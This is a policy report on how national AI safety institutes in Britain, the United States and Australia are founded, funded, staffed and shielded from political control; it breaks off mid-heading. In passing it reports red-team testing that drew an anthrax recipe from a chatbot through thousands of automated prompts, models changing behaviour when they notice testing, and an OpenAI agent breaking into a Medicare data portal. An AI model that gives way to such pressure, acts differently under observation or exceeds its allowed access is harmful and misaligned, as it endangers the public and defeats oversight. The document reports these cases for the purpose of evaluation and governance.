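# How New Government AI Safety Bodies Build Technical Staff, Testing Ability and Independence

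## What government AI safety bodies are and what they need to be able to do

A national AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain launched the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. By May 2026 Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar institutes, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (the UK institute). The American one, a unit of the Commerce Department (the US centre), has been renamed twice. Neither can order a company to do anything, and both need a company's consent to get access to a model before its public release.

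### Why governments want their own testers

In 2023 the companies that trained the strongest AI systems (developers such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI) ran most of the tests on them, and no outsider could check the results. This was a main argument of *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, later said that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". Developers also had no common testing standard, and they couldn't answer some questions themselves, because judging whether a model helps someone build a weapon requires secret knowledge that only governments hold.

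A second argument is that ministers cannot write sensible rules for a technology they do not understand, and most of what they hear about it comes from the firms that sell it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, complained in 2026 that briefings to US policymakers were rare, and "high-level and sanitized" when they happened, because nobody in government had the time and skill to produce better answers. What was missing is usually called state capacity, a government's ability to do what it sets out to do. Here, that means understanding and testing AI systems with people and tools it can direct.

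In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Governments' responses gave a rough measure of state capacity. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, so it emphasised the gaps. The US centre, then called CAISI, reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Besides testers, state capacity requires someone to get their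 results to the officials who must act on them.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The UK institute's work in spring 2026 covered all three, according to The Indian Express. To test ability, its staff gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and the models could finish it far faster. To test tendencies, staff studied whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour. To test what a model can be made to do, four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to produce anthrax. It refused at first, but after they sent it thousands of automated prompts, it supplied a list of materials and a recipe.

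Much of the skill in testing is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless. Scoring also takes judgement. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it brute-forced an answer, or failed only because the question was flawed.

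DSIT wrote that the UK institute's evaluations would improve understanding and give early warning, but would not be pass/fail tests. The institute would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

### Which jobs need scientists on the staff

Governments can give a safety body any mix of five jobs: testing, research, standards work, advice and enforcement. That mix largely determines who the body needs to hire.

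Testing is the work that most needs in-house scientists. Contractors can build parts of a test, but testing for weapons and cyberattack risks draws on secret information, and a government that contracts out all of its elicitation cannot tell a good attempt from a poor one. Testing also takes most of the money. IFP estimated the cost of everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to the US centre. The direct work came to $52m a year, excluding computing, contracts and support staff. About three quarters of that was for building tests and standards ($24.6m) and for monitoring the field and running the tests ($13.7m).

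Research is easier to hand to outside teams. The UK institute has more than £15m for grants to such teams, and IFP expects that much of the open work on hidden "backdoors" in models could happen outside government. A body still needs a few researchers of its own to pick the projects and judge the results. Standards work, which means agreeing guidelines with industry and other countries, needs people to convene the talks and a handful of specialists. The US centre can borrow some of these people from its host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long done standards work for other technologies.

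A small team can brief a minister, but it has to know things that developers have not told it, so it also needs testers. Enforcement requires lawyers and a statute as well. The UK institute "is not a regulator", according to its founding paper, and the web page of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, mentions only voluntary agreements with developers. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and to fine them. An enforcer needs technical evidence as much as an adviser does, and probably more, because companies will contest that evidence.

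### From a taskforce to a family of institutes

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with initial funding of £100m. That year Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street, and he recalls that the pace of development surprised even them. The New York Times report traces the institute, which would later test the three companies' products, to that meeting.

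The UK launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute. The taskforce's other duties, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI, stayed with policy officials in the department, so the people who tested AI no longer had to promote it as well. At launch, the institute had two partners, the US AI Safety Institute and Singapore (through its Infocomm Media Development Authority), according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By July 2025, a Canadian AI Safety Institute was backing a British research fund, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 as a branch of its industry department and opened it in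 2026.

Both of the older bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute, which also gained a team on criminal misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change Carvao (2025) dates to 3 June 2025. FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, said its main role appeared to be "more or less the same". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the American body's third and present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence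 (CAISSI). The order very likely explains the change. The new term covers the same technology, because the order kept the government's existing legal definition of AI.

### Independence from whom

A government AI safety body is independent if it is free to choose its tests, reach its own findings and publish them. Developers, ministers and foreign governments can all take that freedom away. A body may be protected from one of them but not another, so each needs its own check.

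The British renaming shows the difference. In 2023 the founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early priorities for evaluation. In February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said in the same release that its work "won't change". The narrower focus can be defended, but a minister announced what the institute would leave out, and no developer had to act. In a starker American case, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff of the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

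Foreign influence gets less attention, perhaps because the partners are friendly. The US centre's listed tasks include representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A country that relies on the centre's measurements instead of making its own lets a body with those tasks choose what to test and which results to publish, even if the measurements are sound.

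### Staff, money and powers

Most of the published budget figures for the UK institute come from a single plan, though they seem to contradict one another. DSIT (2025) set aside £66m for the financial year 2025/26 and £60m for each of the four years after it. Those four years add up to the £240m that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported in June 2025. The £240m is the institute's budget for 2026/27 to 2029/30, but Mint made it look like an additional grant in September 2026 by putting it next to "an annual budget of about £66 million". The AI Security Institute's website still gave £66m a year in June 2026, after the lower figure had taken effect.

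The New York Times report gave no breakdown of its £360m figure. The 2025/26 budget and the four-year plan add up to £306m. The other £54m could plausibly be earlier spending, given the taskforce's £100m, but that is a guess. The four-year plan's £240m and the £120m in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also add up to £360m, but this is a coincidence, because the Treasury announced the £120m in October, five months after the newspaper's report. The Treasury described the £120m as additional but gave no period for it. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40m a year and raise the annual budget to £100m.

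Congress appropriated up to $10m for the US centre for fiscal year 2026. IFP puts the centre's funding that year at about $15m because it includes part of a $10m loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The loan runs out, so $10m is the better guide to the centre's continuing funding. The president requested $27m for 2027. IFP estimates that a minimal centre would cost $26m a year, and one that could do all the work set out for it in the Action Plan would cost $84m.

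At the exchange rate in the New York Times report (about $1.33 to the pound), £60m is $80m, which is eight times the American appropriation and a little over five times the appropriation plus the loan. IFP adds that the US would have to spend $850m a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending, but that comparison is of little use because a bigger government budget does not mean more models to test. IFP's estimate of $84m (roughly £63m) is more useful. IFP built it up from tasks and salaries, and it came out close to what Britain was already spending, though IFP did check its staffing against the British body.

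| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | Taskforce April 2023; institute 2 November 2023 | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | No official headcount on its web page (November 2026); $15m would pay for about 43 technical staff at IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 each |
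| Budget | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, October 2025); £120m more, period not stated (HM Treasury, October 2026) | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026, about $15m with the loan; $27m requested for 2027 (IFP, 2026) |
| Legal powers | None over developers; not a regulator (DSIT, 2023) | Voluntary agreements only (NIST, November 2026) |

A change to the last row would not necessarily bring powers of compulsion. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the US centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself let it demand a model.

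### What the companies have and the government lacks

More money would help the US centre a good deal, but money alone would not give the government the people, models and knowledge that a new body needs most, because these are mostly inside the companies it tests.

The UK institute has recruited senior staff from AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Below the top posts, the institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale dealt with his conflict of interest, but similar conflicts will keep arising at a body that must recruit from a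 handful of firms.

DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that the UK institute's research would depend on access to models. At that point the leading companies had pledged access, but the institute had no legal right to it. CAISI, the US centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want those versions because refusals can hide what a model can do, and only the developer can supply them for an unreleased model.

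Developers decide how much to tell testers about how a model was made, and accounts differ on how much they share. The New York Times reported that the UK institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained, while the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if the companies discuss their methods but withhold the details.

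Developers already offer government bodies substantial help. Companies had volunteered to second staff to the UK institute before it opened. OpenAI has urged US policymakers to give more money to the centre that tests its models. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100m of public funds and model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic with a stated value of up to £200m. That lab's job is to detect biological threats, and it does not judge its donors' models, but a testing body that accepted help on the same scale would.

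## Choosing a legal basis, a host and protection from political control

Before a new safety body can hire anyone or sign an agreement with a developer, the government must decide which organisation will employ its staff and who can overrule them. Governments tend to rush this decision because they want testing to start. The body then takes on its host's pay rules, minister and other goals.

### Four places to put it

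A branch of a ministry is usually the quickest option, and Britain and Australia both chose it. A minister can create one without a new law by announcing and funding it, and its staff sit near the officials who write policy. But ministers can narrow or close it just as easily. Australia's government spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening an expert body on AI, then scrapped it in February 2026 with little explanation, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*. That body was only advisory, but a branch of a department has no stronger legal protection.

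The United States put its centre inside NIST, a standards agency that already had laboratories and long experience of working with industry. This option also needs no new law. A unit inside an agency sits a step further from the minister, which gives it some protection from daily politics, but the people who make the big decisions may forget to consult it.

A government can also ask a university or research institute to host the work, as Singapore did in 2024 when it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. A university can pay above civil service scales, and its scientists are used to choosing their own methods. But its staff will find it harder to get access to secret information or meet with ministers, and the ministry can still decline to renew the grant. Many universities also take research money from AI companies, so a founder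 who chooses a university to avoid political control should check who else funds it.

A statutory agency, which a parliament creates by law, takes the longest to set up. None of the three main cases is one. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News pointed to an American example from another industry, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A law can fix an agency's powers, protect its head from dismissal and require it to publish, but only if legislators include those provisions.

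| Form | Speed of set-up | Freedom over pay | Closeness to decisions | Protection from interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of a ministry (UK, Australia) | Months | Low, unless the government grants exceptions | High, if ministers take an interest | Weak: a minister can change the remit by announcement |
| Unit in a standards agency (US) | Months | Low to moderate | Moderate to low | Weak in law, some from the host's reputation |
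| Body in a research institute (Singapore) | Months, if the host already does related work | High | Low | Moderate against ministers, depending on who funds the host |
| Statutory agency (none of the main cases) | Years | As the law allows | Varies | Potentially strong, depending on the clauses |

The host's other duties may matter as much as its legal form. Australia's institute belongs to the industry department, whose ministers also want to attract AI investment. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some members of Congress see this as a reason to move the centre. In 2023, Britain moved the job of promoting AI from its testers to another group, but kept both groups in the same department under the same minister.

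### Australia's plan on paper

Australia's process for setting up its institute is easy to follow because the industry department released its ministerial briefings under freedom-of-information law. Officials cleared the first briefing, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), on 24 November 2025. The next day, ministers announced an institute to "evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely actions" (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*).

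The first week's tasks were administrative. Officials had to form a project board and a management team, write the establishment plan, start planning the recruitment of a head, and weigh the institute's needs against the department's usual work. The plan's governance tasks were to define the scope, risks and measures of success, confirm the budget, and find people in personnel, IT, communications and property who would support the project. The main risks officials listed were a lack of interest from recruits, slow IT procurement and poor cooperation between parts of the department. A project board can help reduce the last two, which is a reason for founders not to skip this work.

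In December, the government published its National AI Plan and held talks with outsiders about what the institute should deliver. Hiring staff, buying computer systems and building a testing capability came next. The officials warned that recruitment and procurement would take several months and would slow down over the summer holidays. They set a deadline of 30 April 2026, a little over five months after the announcement, for having in-house testing of advanced models running.

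Part of the institute already existed within the department, which had the beginnings of a team that tracked AI risks and harms and handled international talks on AI safety. This head start is an advantage of being a ministry branch, but a branch must also follow the ministry's rules. The institute had to hire through ordinary public service procedures and buy its computers under the government's general rules on procurement, finance and security.

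A second briefing, from February 2026, set out the institute's funding and structure. The department received A$29.8m over four years from 2025/26 and A$7.9m a year from 2029/30. The first sum averages A$7.45m a year, so the permanent funding keeps the institute's budget close to its initial level. Based on figures in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), Singapore spends about A$11m a year on its institute and Canada about A$10m.

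The institute has four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks tracks new developments and the harms that AI is already causing.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government and checks whether the responsible agencies act on the risks that the institute has raised.

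Only one of the four does hands-on testing. This is a reasonable design for an adviser, and officials were clear that they were building one. The institute has no statutory powers, enforces nothing and offers no public advice service. *General Manager AI Safety Institute*, the advertisement for its head, also described the job as "not a statutory position".

The plan for publishing was weaker. The department made the National AI Centre, another of its units, the main channel for passing the institute's insights to industry and the public. This can save a small team effort, since the Centre already has the contacts, but it puts a second office between the testers and their readers. The National AI Plan promised regulators "independent advice" from the institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*), but the institute's head would work inside a policy division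 of the department. The promise would be easier to believe if the institute had to publish its test results itself, under its own name.

### Whether Australia met its deadline

Australia probably missed the date for in-house testing, although some testing may have started by then. The institute had no permanent head on 30 April. The government appointed Kate Conroy in May, according to Shepparton News. Conroy is a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. At a hearing in June, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why the government had not announced the appointment.

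In July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave the fullest public account of the institute's start. He said in *AI Safety Forum* that it was testing advanced models "with technical partners" and had begun in its first month of operations, but he did not say when that month was. The department had expected operations to start in April, so the first tests could have fallen before the deadline. But testing with partners is weaker than the in-house capability that the officials had promised. Partners can supply the computers, the test software and most of the skill, and a government that depends on them for all three would struggle to check a result it doubted. If the in-house capability had been ready, Charlton could easily have said so, but he did not.

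A delay of a few months would be minor. Officials had named recruitment and IT as the risks, and the lack of a head suggests that recruitment was at least part of the problem. Other founders should appoint the head before setting a date for the first in-house test, because that person will want to choose the senior testers and the equipment.

In July, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his own department to draft national AI standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. This would separate the staff who write the standards from those who test the models, who remain in the industry department.

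In September, the government learned that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, in June. On 10 November, Albanese proposed a separate AI safety regulator that could penalise companies, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). Companies would have to report security incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the institute would do the checks and stay with its current host. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

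If the law passes, the regulator will fine developers that refuse a test, which will give the institute backing that its British and American counterparts lack. Keeping the two bodies apart has some merit, since companies may talk more frankly about technical matters with testers who don't issue fines. But companies will soon see that the two are connected, because the regulator will use the test results as evidence, and will ask who produced those results and how. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the government will find people able to do the assessments, and the branch, which has about A$7.5m a year, doesn't have a good answer yet.

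### The US centre from April to November 2026

The American centre is the best case for studying political control because so much happened to it in eight months. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer linked the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The same month, he was replaced by Chris Fall, who had once run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary.

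At about that time Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a news site. The report's source for the invitation was an unnamed Commerce official. If the official was right, the White House was involved in running the centre well before the other disputes of the year.

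In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. He gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that defends critical infrastructure. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre and that the administration had told it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

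One objection came from Ted Budd, a senator in the president's own Republican party. In a letter on 26 June, he asked for the centre's research to be published "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He addressed the letter to Kratsios and Cairncross, who were already helping to run the centre, according to The Information.

Fall resigned in July after three months. His departure may have been planned, since a department official said that everyone had understood the job as temporary from the start, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Raman was still acting head on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks after the resignation.

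In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described on 8 November may well be part of the same arrangement. The Associated Press relied on former officials, but The Information's source for the planned move was a serving White House official who defended it, so the centre's closer tie to the White House is fairly well established. It is less clear whether the three officials had moved by November.

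### Which publications stopped

Accounts of the June order disagree about how much it covered. Transformer wrote that it stopped model assessment reports, and Budd wrote that it covered findings from tests of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The Associated Press reported more broadly that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

That last version is too broad, because the centre must have published at least one assessment after the order. Its page on NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal's story. The assessment's title still uses the name CAISI, so it was probably published before the name changed in the autumn.

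The most likely explanation is that the order covered only American models, or that officials enforced it only for them. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the centre could test it without a company's permission and had no confidential information to protect. The administration also benefits from reports that make Chinese models look bad. Budd's letter cited two earlier reports, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and praised the centre for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. Officials may instead have made a single exception or relaxed the order later in the summer.

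Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still evaluating advanced models and doing research. The public no longer got reports on how the leading American models performed, but officials and developers could presumably still see the results.

If the centre is allowed to publish only on Chinese models, its reputation will suffer more than if it published nothing. A reader of the GLM-5.2 assessment can't tell whether an American model would have done better on the same tests.

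There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a report that explains in detail how a model finds security holes could help an attacker. The June order also put the measurement of cyber abilities under agencies that are used to keeping such details secret. But this is a reason to cut the dangerous passages, not to withhold a summary as well. The British institute published its findings even on Mythos.

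### Whether closeness to the White House helps

Supporters of the move say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a case, because the centre had little influence where it was. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre played only a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on a contest between the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and others who could influence the president.

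Britain's institute shows that a safety body can work well while close to government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. These links give the institute a way to influence government decisions, and it has continued to publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their recent models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

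The critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration is turning model safety into a national security matter. Decisions would then happen in secret, and consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would get less attention.

The record so far supports the critics, though it is short. If Kratsios and Cairncross began co-managing the centre in April, closer White House involvement had lasted about seven months by November. In that time the centre lost its public reports on American models, had no permanent director for almost four months, and gained little visible influence over the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. The president has requested more money for 2027, but in November the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation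 at $10m. The administration may yet give the centre a central role in its voluntary testing framework, which would strengthen the supporters' argument.

No public evidence shows that anyone changed a finding. The damage so far is to publication, but that can be enough to undermine a body's independence. An official who can block a report doesn't need to edit it, and testers will learn which results are likely to cause trouble.

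Much also depends on who moves. If three senior officials go to the White House and the testers stay at NIST, the president's staff will get better briefings, but a centre that already lacks a director will lose three more of its leaders. A liaison officer could carry results to the White House with much less loss to the centre. The British example suggests that senior scientists can advise the head of government as often as he or she likes, provided that someone else decides what the institute publishes. Even in Britain, this arrangement rests on custom, and no statute stops a minister from doing what the White House did in June.

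### What a law would fix

In June, the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20m a year for 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100m a year, then withdrew it. House rules prevented the increase because, according to Transformer, an introduced bill cannot give an agency more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which in this case was $20m.

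Over six years, the two totals are $120m and $600m. Even the smaller sum is only a permission to spend, since Congress must still appropriate the money each year. It averages $20m a year, below IFP's minimum of $26m. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, conceded that nobody yet knew the right number, and withdrew that amendment too.

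He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100m for the centre, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors that developers would have to use. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats found too sweeping, so the bill has little chance in the current Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act orders only a study of whether to move the centre. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, State or War as hosts, but each has its own interests in AI, and a new host would not by itself stop the White House from intervening.

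Supporters say that a law would shield the centre from political pressure and help it attract staff. The centre was not threatened with abolition in 2026, though, and a law that only named it and its duties would not have saved Burns's job or kept the reports coming. Such a law might have made it harder to formally transfer the whole centre, but it could hardly have stopped three officials from taking calls from Kratsios. Each of these problems needs its own clause, and neither Roll Call nor Transformer reports that either bill includes a fixed term for the director or a right to publish.

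A fixed term would help protect the centre's director from dismissal. It might last five years, longer than a presidential term, with early removal only for misconduct or neglect. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the US Supreme Court struck down a similar rule protecting the single head of a consumer finance agency. The centre's director ranks much lower, below both the head of NIST and the commerce secretary, so some protection might survive, though Congress should expect a challenge.

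A more modest alternative is to make the head a career civil servant. Australia has something close to this, because its Public Service Act bars ministers from directing a department's chief on the employment of a particular person. The law does not give Conroy a fixed term, but a minister who disliked her findings could not simply order her dismissal.

Fixed terms don't prevent vacancies. An administration that can't remove a director may prefer not to appoint one, and a busy acting head from the parent agency is unlikely to start disputes over publication. A law could set a deadline for filling the post and let the centre's senior scientist act as director in the meantime.

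The right to publish would have made the most difference in 2026. A workable clause would require the centre to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within a set time, say 90 days, leaving out only what falls under listed exceptions, such as a developer's trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. Any official who blocked a summary would have to send signed reasons to a congressional committee, in confidence if necessary. The clause would also need to define what belongs in the classified process that the president set up by order in June. Under that order, the director of the NSA decides when to share results with developers and researchers, so without a clear definition an official could hide an unwelcome finding by moving it into the classified system.

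American developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and this right may lead some to refuse, because they would know that a bad result will become public. Briefly delaying publication until the model's release would ease much of that worry. If developers still refused, Congress would have to choose between accepting fewer tests and making them a legal requirement.

Australia could use a single law to make companies accept independent checks and to settle who decides whether the public sees the institute's results. Its government already plans to require the checks, and the details of the bill are due by the end of 2026. The plans that Information Age reported in November cover companies' duties and the regulator's powers, but not who will decide whether to publish the results.

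## Hiring and keeping technical staff

Australia's planned law will give its institute more models to check, so the institute will need people with the skills to do it. AI companies want the same people and pay far more, yet the UK institute has built a technical staff of more than 100. A new body therefore has a chance of hiring them if it can make offers quickly and give recruits work they would struggle to find elsewhere.

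### The first posts and the order to fill them

A testing body needs five kinds of specialist:

- Evaluation scientists decide what to measure, design the test and judge what a result proves.
- Research engineers build the software that runs a model through a task thousands of times, and do much of the elicitation.
- Domain experts in cyber security, biology and chemistry can tell whether a model's answer would help a real attacker or only sounds right.
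- Security staff protect unreleased models, secret test questions and unpublished results.
- Advisers turn results into something that a minister or regulator can use.

The first hire after the head should be a chief scientist or research director, because good researchers will ask who will lead them. A recruiter who knows the field should follow soon after. DSIT's *Recruitment Lead*, a job notice from September 2024, shows that the UK institute was still adding recruiters ten months after its launch. The institute also created a deputy director's post for talent and operations, with a seat on its executive committee. The AI Security Institute said the deputy director would have to be as comfortable with Treasury processes as with a conversation about AI models. A small body can't afford a deputy director for this, but it can have one person work only on hiring for the first year. It also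 needs a security officer before it receives its first unreleased model.

Engineers and scientists come next, and they should start at about the same time. *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* described an early British hiring round with more than 20 roles, including research scientists, research engineers, software engineers, frontend developers and user interface designers. The institute needed so many engineers because most tests are software that somebody has to build. IFP expects the US centre to need most of its engineers early on for the same reason. Once the first tests exist, some of those engineers can switch to running them.

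The same British round included a lead for cyber misuse and one for loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction. Hiring one lead for each main risk first and the rest of the team later suits a small body and lets it cover new risks as they appear. The UK institute advertised for criminal-misuse specialists only in July 2025, five months after it gained a team on that subject, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. Biology and chemistry experts are an exception, because they often need the highest security clearance and their vetting should start early.

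Most of the advisers can come from the ministry. They are the easiest people for a government to find, but a founder who hires them first may end up with a body that writes about AI without being able to test it.

### What governments pay

The UK institute advertises five pay levels for technical staff. The Australian institute's first job notices, most of which closed on 18 January 2026, used ordinary public service grades. American federal pay has a general ceiling and a second, higher ceiling on pay including bonuses.

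| Employer and post | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | 2026 |
| UK institute, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | 2026 |
| UK institute, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | 2026 |
| UK institute, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | 2026 |
| UK institute, level 7 | £145,000 | 2026 |
| Australian institute, AI risk specialist (two grades) | A$99,000–A$107,000 or A$122,000–A$130,000 | January 2026 |
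| Australian institute, research scientist or engineer | A$122,000–A$173,000 | January 2026 |
| Australian institute, head of research and testing | A$180,000–A$200,000 | January 2026 |
| US federal staff, top of the general scale | $195,200 | 2025 |
| US federal staff, limit including bonuses | $250,600 | 2025 |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical staff. Each salary combines a base that fits civil service scales with a "technical allowance". At level 7 the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, almost half of the total. The institute makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base only. At level 7 that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution covered the full salary. The allowance is therefore a fairly cheap way to raise pay, though part of the saving comes from lower pension contributions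 for the employee.

In June 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post in an AI security unit, well below the pay for even the lowest British level in the table.

Even with the allowance, the top of the UK institute's advertised pay range has risen only about 7% since November 2023, when its first notices offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack, a technology news site. An October 2025 notice, copied by IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* page, had the same £145,000 maximum as in 2026, with a lower base and a larger allowance. Only the most senior posts have had scope for higher pay. In a 2025 notice, the AI Security Institute said it would consider paying a research director more than £145,000.

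American agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But salary and bonuses together are capped at $250,600, so someone on $195,200 can gain at most $55,400, or 28%. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 America First Policy Institute brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, puts the median software engineer's pay in the AI industry at over $500,000. OPM can let an agency exceed the cap for a critical post, and IFP notes that NIST has its own authority to pay senior scientists above the general scale.

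Pay ceilings probably matter less than this gap suggests. At $1.33 to the pound, the UK institute's £145,000 is about $193,000, almost exactly the top of the American general scale. If that pay can support a technical staff of more than 100 in London, where the institute's hiring rivals include Google DeepMind, the American ceiling can't be the main reason the US centre is small. A lack of money for posts is a better explanation, since the centre's 2026 budget would cover only about 43 technical staff at IFP's estimated cost.

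American recruits give up more pay, because the best-paid alternatives are in their own country. The founder of a new body should still ask for an allowance like the British one. But if the finance ministry will agree to only one request, funding ten more posts is worth more than raising the pay ceiling for three.

### Getting an offer out in time

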